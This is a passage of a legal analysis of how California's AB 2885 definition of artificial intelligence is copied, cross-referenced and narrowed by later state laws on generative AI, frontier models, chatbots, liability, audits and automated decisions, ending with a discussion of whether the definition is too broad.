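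The lender with the fitted scorecard could therefore lose that defence in a lawsuit, even though the card generates no content and has no public users. If the lender used the manager's card, the section probably wouldn't apply. Even if it did apply, the lender would lose little, since it could hardly argue that a program adding up its manager's points had acted on its own.

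## Which California laws use the definition, and how they narrow it

Most of the later California laws that use AB 2885's definition copy its words instead of referring to Section 11546.45.5. They usually then define a narrower term, such as "generative artificial intelligence system" or "frontier model", and attach their duties to that. Whether a duty applies therefore depends on how the law that imposes it defines AI and on the other conditions a system or company must meet.

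| Law | Source of its definition of AI | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the sections amended by AB 2885 | Reference to Section 11546.45.5 | The subject of each section |
| SB 942 (2024), on identifying AI content | Copied wording | Generative systems with over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users |
| AB 2013 (2024), on training data | Copied wording | Generative systems available to the public |
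| SB 243 (2025), on companion chatbots | Copied wording | Chatbots able to meet a user's social needs |
| SB 53 (2025), on frontier AI safety | Copied wording, as the definition of an "artificial intelligence model" | Computing power and, for some duties, revenue |
| AB 316 (2025), on defences in lawsuits | Copied wording | No limit on the kind or size of system |

### Copies and cross-references

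Whether a law copies the definition or refers to it matters if the Legislature changes the original. If the Legislature rewrote the awkward autonomy clause in Section 11546.45.5, for example, laws that had copied the clause would keep the old version until each was amended. Until then, a lawyer could argue that the old and new wordings had different meanings.

The effect on a law that only refers to the section is harder to predict. The leading case is *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1948. California's Alien Land Law let Japanese citizens lease property to the extent that a treaty between Japan and the United States allowed, but the treaty had since ended. The court held that the state law had incorporated the treaty's terms as they stood when California adopted the law, so those terms still applied after the treaty ended. Under the general rule,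 a reference to a specific provision incorporates its wording at that time, while a reference to a whole body of law also incorporates later changes. Courts use this rule as a guide to the Legislature's intent, and clear evidence of a different intent overrides it.

If the Legislature repealed Section 11546.45.5, a court following *Palermo* would probably keep reading the 2024 wording into the sections that refer to it. The effect of an amendment is less certain. Several California codes, including the Government Code, generally provide that a reference to another law includes its later amendments, which favours the new wording. The Legislature could avoid a dispute by stating which version applies.

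In the committee analysis, staff had suggested that later bills could "refer to this common definition". The 2024 bills copied it instead, possibly because of timing. Newsom signed SB 942 nine days before AB 2885, and if he had vetoed AB 2885, a reference to its definition would have pointed to text that never became law. Timing doesn't explain why the Legislature copied the wording again in 2025. To update the shared definition, the Legislature would now have to amend each copy.

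### The generative AI laws of 2024

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, is the clearest example of a law that starts with the broad definition and narrows it. The April 2024 version of the bill defined AI almost as federal law does, but the enacted version uses AB 2885's wording. According to *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* (2025), the law requires certain developers to offer free tools for detecting AI-generated content and visible markings for that content.

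Under the California Business and Professions Code, a company has these duties only if its product passes three tests:

1. It is artificial intelligence.
2. It can generate synthetic content, such as text, images, video or audio, that emulates the structure and characteristics of its training data.
3. It has over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users, and the public can access it in California.

The loan scorecard fitted to past data fails the second test, and an image generator with 200,000 monthly users fails the third. Only a system with training data can pass the second test, so nobody has to decide whether a hand-built program such as Deep Blue can "infer", which is the hardest question about the definition.

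The million users needed to meet the threshold apparently don't have to be in California, since the section requires only that the system be publicly accessible there. It is also unclear whose users count when a developer supplies its system to other companies' apps. For a developer near the threshold, these questions matter more than the meaning of AI. The act's current text may differ from the version described here, because Newsom signed a law strengthening it in September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

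AB 2013, the training data law, changed in a similar way but in two stages. In April 2024 its definition combined "human-defined objectives" with the ability to generate content. By June the definition used AB 2885's wording, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024), but the bill still covered every kind of AI. Developers would have had to publish a summary of the training data for any AI system available to Californians, including the data's sources, the number of data points and whether the data contained copyrighted or personal information. The only exceptions were for certain security, aviation and defence systems.

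AB 2013, as enacted in Sections 3110 and 3111 of the Civil Code, applies only to generative AI. It has no minimum number of users, so a developer too small for SB 942 to cover may still have to publish a summary.

SB 896, a bill on the state's use of generative AI, did not define AI in April. By July it defined AI in AB 2885's words and generative AI almost exactly as SB 942 did, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 896* (2024). That version required state agencies to tell people when they used generative AI to communicate with them directly, so an agency that used AI only to predict demand for a service would have had no such duty.

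Within a few months, all three bills were using the same definition, although two had started with different ones and the third with none. This is good evidence that AB 2885 achieved its main aim even before it became law. AB 2885's author chaired the Assembly committee responsible for privacy and AI bills, which probably helped.

### AB 316 and liability

AB 316, which added Section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, uses the definition without narrowing it. The enacted text, *California AB 316* (State of California, 2025), bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously, and it sets no minimum number of users, amount of computing power or level of risk for that bar to apply. A broader definition therefore takes this defence away from more defendants.

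The defence may be of little use to defendants. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reported that there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with it. It cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

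The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) worried that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system's part in an accident. The enacted text allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If a patient sues a hospital over a diagnostic tool, the hospital can't argue that the tool acted on its own, but it can try to show that the tool's mistake didn't cause the injury or that the manufacturer was at fault. The patient must still prove every other part of the case.

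AB 316 also gives courts a good reason to reject the literal reading of the autonomy clause. Under that reading, the maker of a car that always drives itself could blame the car's autonomy for a crash, but the maker of a car that lets the driver take over could not. The Legislature can hardly have meant to allow the defence only for the most autonomous machines.

### SB 53 and AI models

SB 53 imposes safety and transparency duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. In Section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, it defines an "artificial intelligence model" using AB 2885's wording, which makes a model a kind of system. A developer that publishes only a model's files therefore can't avoid SB 53 by arguing that a model isn't a system.

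This wording supports both sides on whether other laws that use the definition cover models. A regulator could cite it as evidence that the Legislature thinks the definition fits a model. A developer could reply that the Legislature used the word "model" when it meant a model, and that the other laws refer to systems.

SB 53 then narrows the definition in stages. A "foundation model" is trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Fitting the three-factor loan scorecard to 10,000 past loans might take a few million operations, less than a billionth of a billionth of the computing threshold. The scorecard is therefore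 not a frontier model under SB 53, however "infer" is interpreted.

Critics of SB 53 focused on these thresholds at a hearing in July 2025, when the bill had a revenue test of $100 million. According to the CalMatters transcript, Ronak Daylami of CalChamber argued that size was a poor proxy for risk, because small companies can build on equally capable models. She said this made the bill "both too broad and too narrow". Robert Boykin of TechNet objected that the bill might regulate low-risk tools simply because a large developer had made them.

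The enacted law partly addresses Boykin's objection, because a model must itself pass the computing threshold to count as a frontier model. It doesn't address Daylami's, and the higher revenue test leaves out more small developers than before. Daylami also asked for narrower definitions of "catastrophic risk" and related terms. Neither witness objected to the definition of AI, and with such a high computing threshold, they had little reason to.

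### The laws signed in 2026

The chatbot laws of 2026 build on SB 243, which copied AB 2885's definition a year earlier. SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user, and excludes bots used only for customer service. SB 1119 amends SB 243 to require risk assessments for child users and independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). A chatbot based on a large language model is plainly AI, so whether these laws cover it depends on whether it is a companion chatbot.

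Newsom signed two laws on AI audits in September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes them as regulating AI auditors and certifying independent organisations to review AI models and systems for safety risks. The July 2025 version of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as an independent audit of an AI system or model that another state statute required. No such statute existed then, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which cited Section 11546.45.5 as the existing definition of AI. Under that version, a company would not have needed an audit just because its system met the definition. If the final law kept this structure, AB 1405 could apply to the audits in SB 1119.

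SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", depends mainly on a different term. The Governor of California announced it as a ban on relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss workers, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that the law refers to "automated decision systems". Under the Government Code's definition of that term, a statistical score can qualify even if it isn't AI. An employer that read only the governor's announcement might wrongly conclude that its older scoring software was exempt. CalChamber complained that SB 947 had "overly broad definitions", but that criticism doesn't necessarily apply to AB 2885.

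Some of the other 2026 laws do depend on the word "AI". AB 1883 restricts workplace surveillance tools that use AI to recognise employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, with an exception for safety. A tool that recognises emotions will almost certainly use a trained model, but a headband that only records brain signals might not infer anything, so its maker could argue that the restriction doesn't apply.

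SB 503 requires developers of clinical decision support systems to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce biased effects. Tobey and colleagues describe these systems as essentially AI that helps with diagnosis or treatment. If AB 2885's wording governs, whether a developer has this duty could depend on whether its system applies preset triage rules or is an expert system. Developers should check the definitions section of the final law.

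Newsom also signed an executive order on 30 September 2026 about the name "artificial intelligence". President Trump had told federal agencies that month to replace the term with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Newsom's office said the order would "actually define" artificial intelligence, but described its effect as keeping that name in California. A governor can't amend a statute by executive order, so the order didn't change the definition in Section 11546.45.5 or in the laws that copied it.

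### State bodies with their own definitions

The California Attorney General's Office used the federal definition of AI in its January 2025 advisory, even though AB 2885 had just taken effect. It added in a footnote that California had recently defined the term "in certain instances". This supports the narrow view of AB 2885's reach. The choice of definition had little practical effect, because the advisory was mostly about laws on unfair competition, discrimination and privacy that apply whether or not a business uses AI.

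The state's privacy agency dropped AI as a separate category from its final rules, which took effect in January 2026. The rules cover "automated decisionmaking technology" that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business therefore has to determine how much a person still decides, regardless of whether the software can infer.

California's civil rights regulators use a third definition of AI in employment rules that took effect in October 2025. It is a shorter definition based on the OECD's, without the words "engineered or". But the main term in the rules is again "automated-decision system". This term includes systems that only help a person make an employment decision, and the systems can be based on ordinary statistics. The employment rules could therefore cover a tool that ranks job applicants even if the privacy rules don't,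 because a manager properly reviews the ranking before making the final choice.

### Is the definition too broad?

The most detailed industry objection to the definition's breadth came in 2024, in the debate on AB 2013. A coalition including TechNet said the bill's definition arguably covered "regression-based models and even the most rudimentary prediction models". It wanted the definition limited to systems that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The bill's June version already had similar wording, so the coalition may have been writing about an earlier draft.

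Its proposed solution would not have worked, because a regression model that scores people without help has some autonomy. But the complaint was fair, since AB 2885's definition probably covers such models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed bankers' and insurers' associations among the bill's opponents. These associations' members used statistical scoring long before chatbots, and the June version could have required them to publish details of their data.

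In the committee analysis, staff had already defended a broad definition that would cover "the greatest possible number of technologies and applications" and so protect as many Californians as possible. They expected each later bill to narrow its own scope. The Legislature followed this plan in AB 2013, keeping the broad definition but limiting the law's duties to generative AI, which excluded ordinary regression models.

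The Legislature met the industry's objection by giving up much of what the California Labor Federation wanted from AB 2013. The federation had supported the bill because AI can help decide whom to hire and how to evaluate employees. But a tool that only ranks applicants doesn't generate synthetic content, so the final law doesn't require its developer to publish anything about its training data.

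The critics are right that the definition leaves most of the narrowing to other laws, but that was intended, and the main laws of 2024 and 2025 mostly do narrow it. SB 942, AB 2013 and SB 53 all exclude ordinary software through other provisions. AB 316 doesn't, but it removes only a weak defence.

The plan is more likely to fail in laws that narrow AI only by its use, as SB 503 does for medicine. The definition then determines which medical software the law covers, and may exclude too much of it. A biased set of hand-written triage rules could harm the same patients as a biased trained model, but its developer could argue that the law doesn't apply because the rules don't infer anything. If the Legislature wants to cover both, it needs a term based on what the software does, such as "automated decision system".
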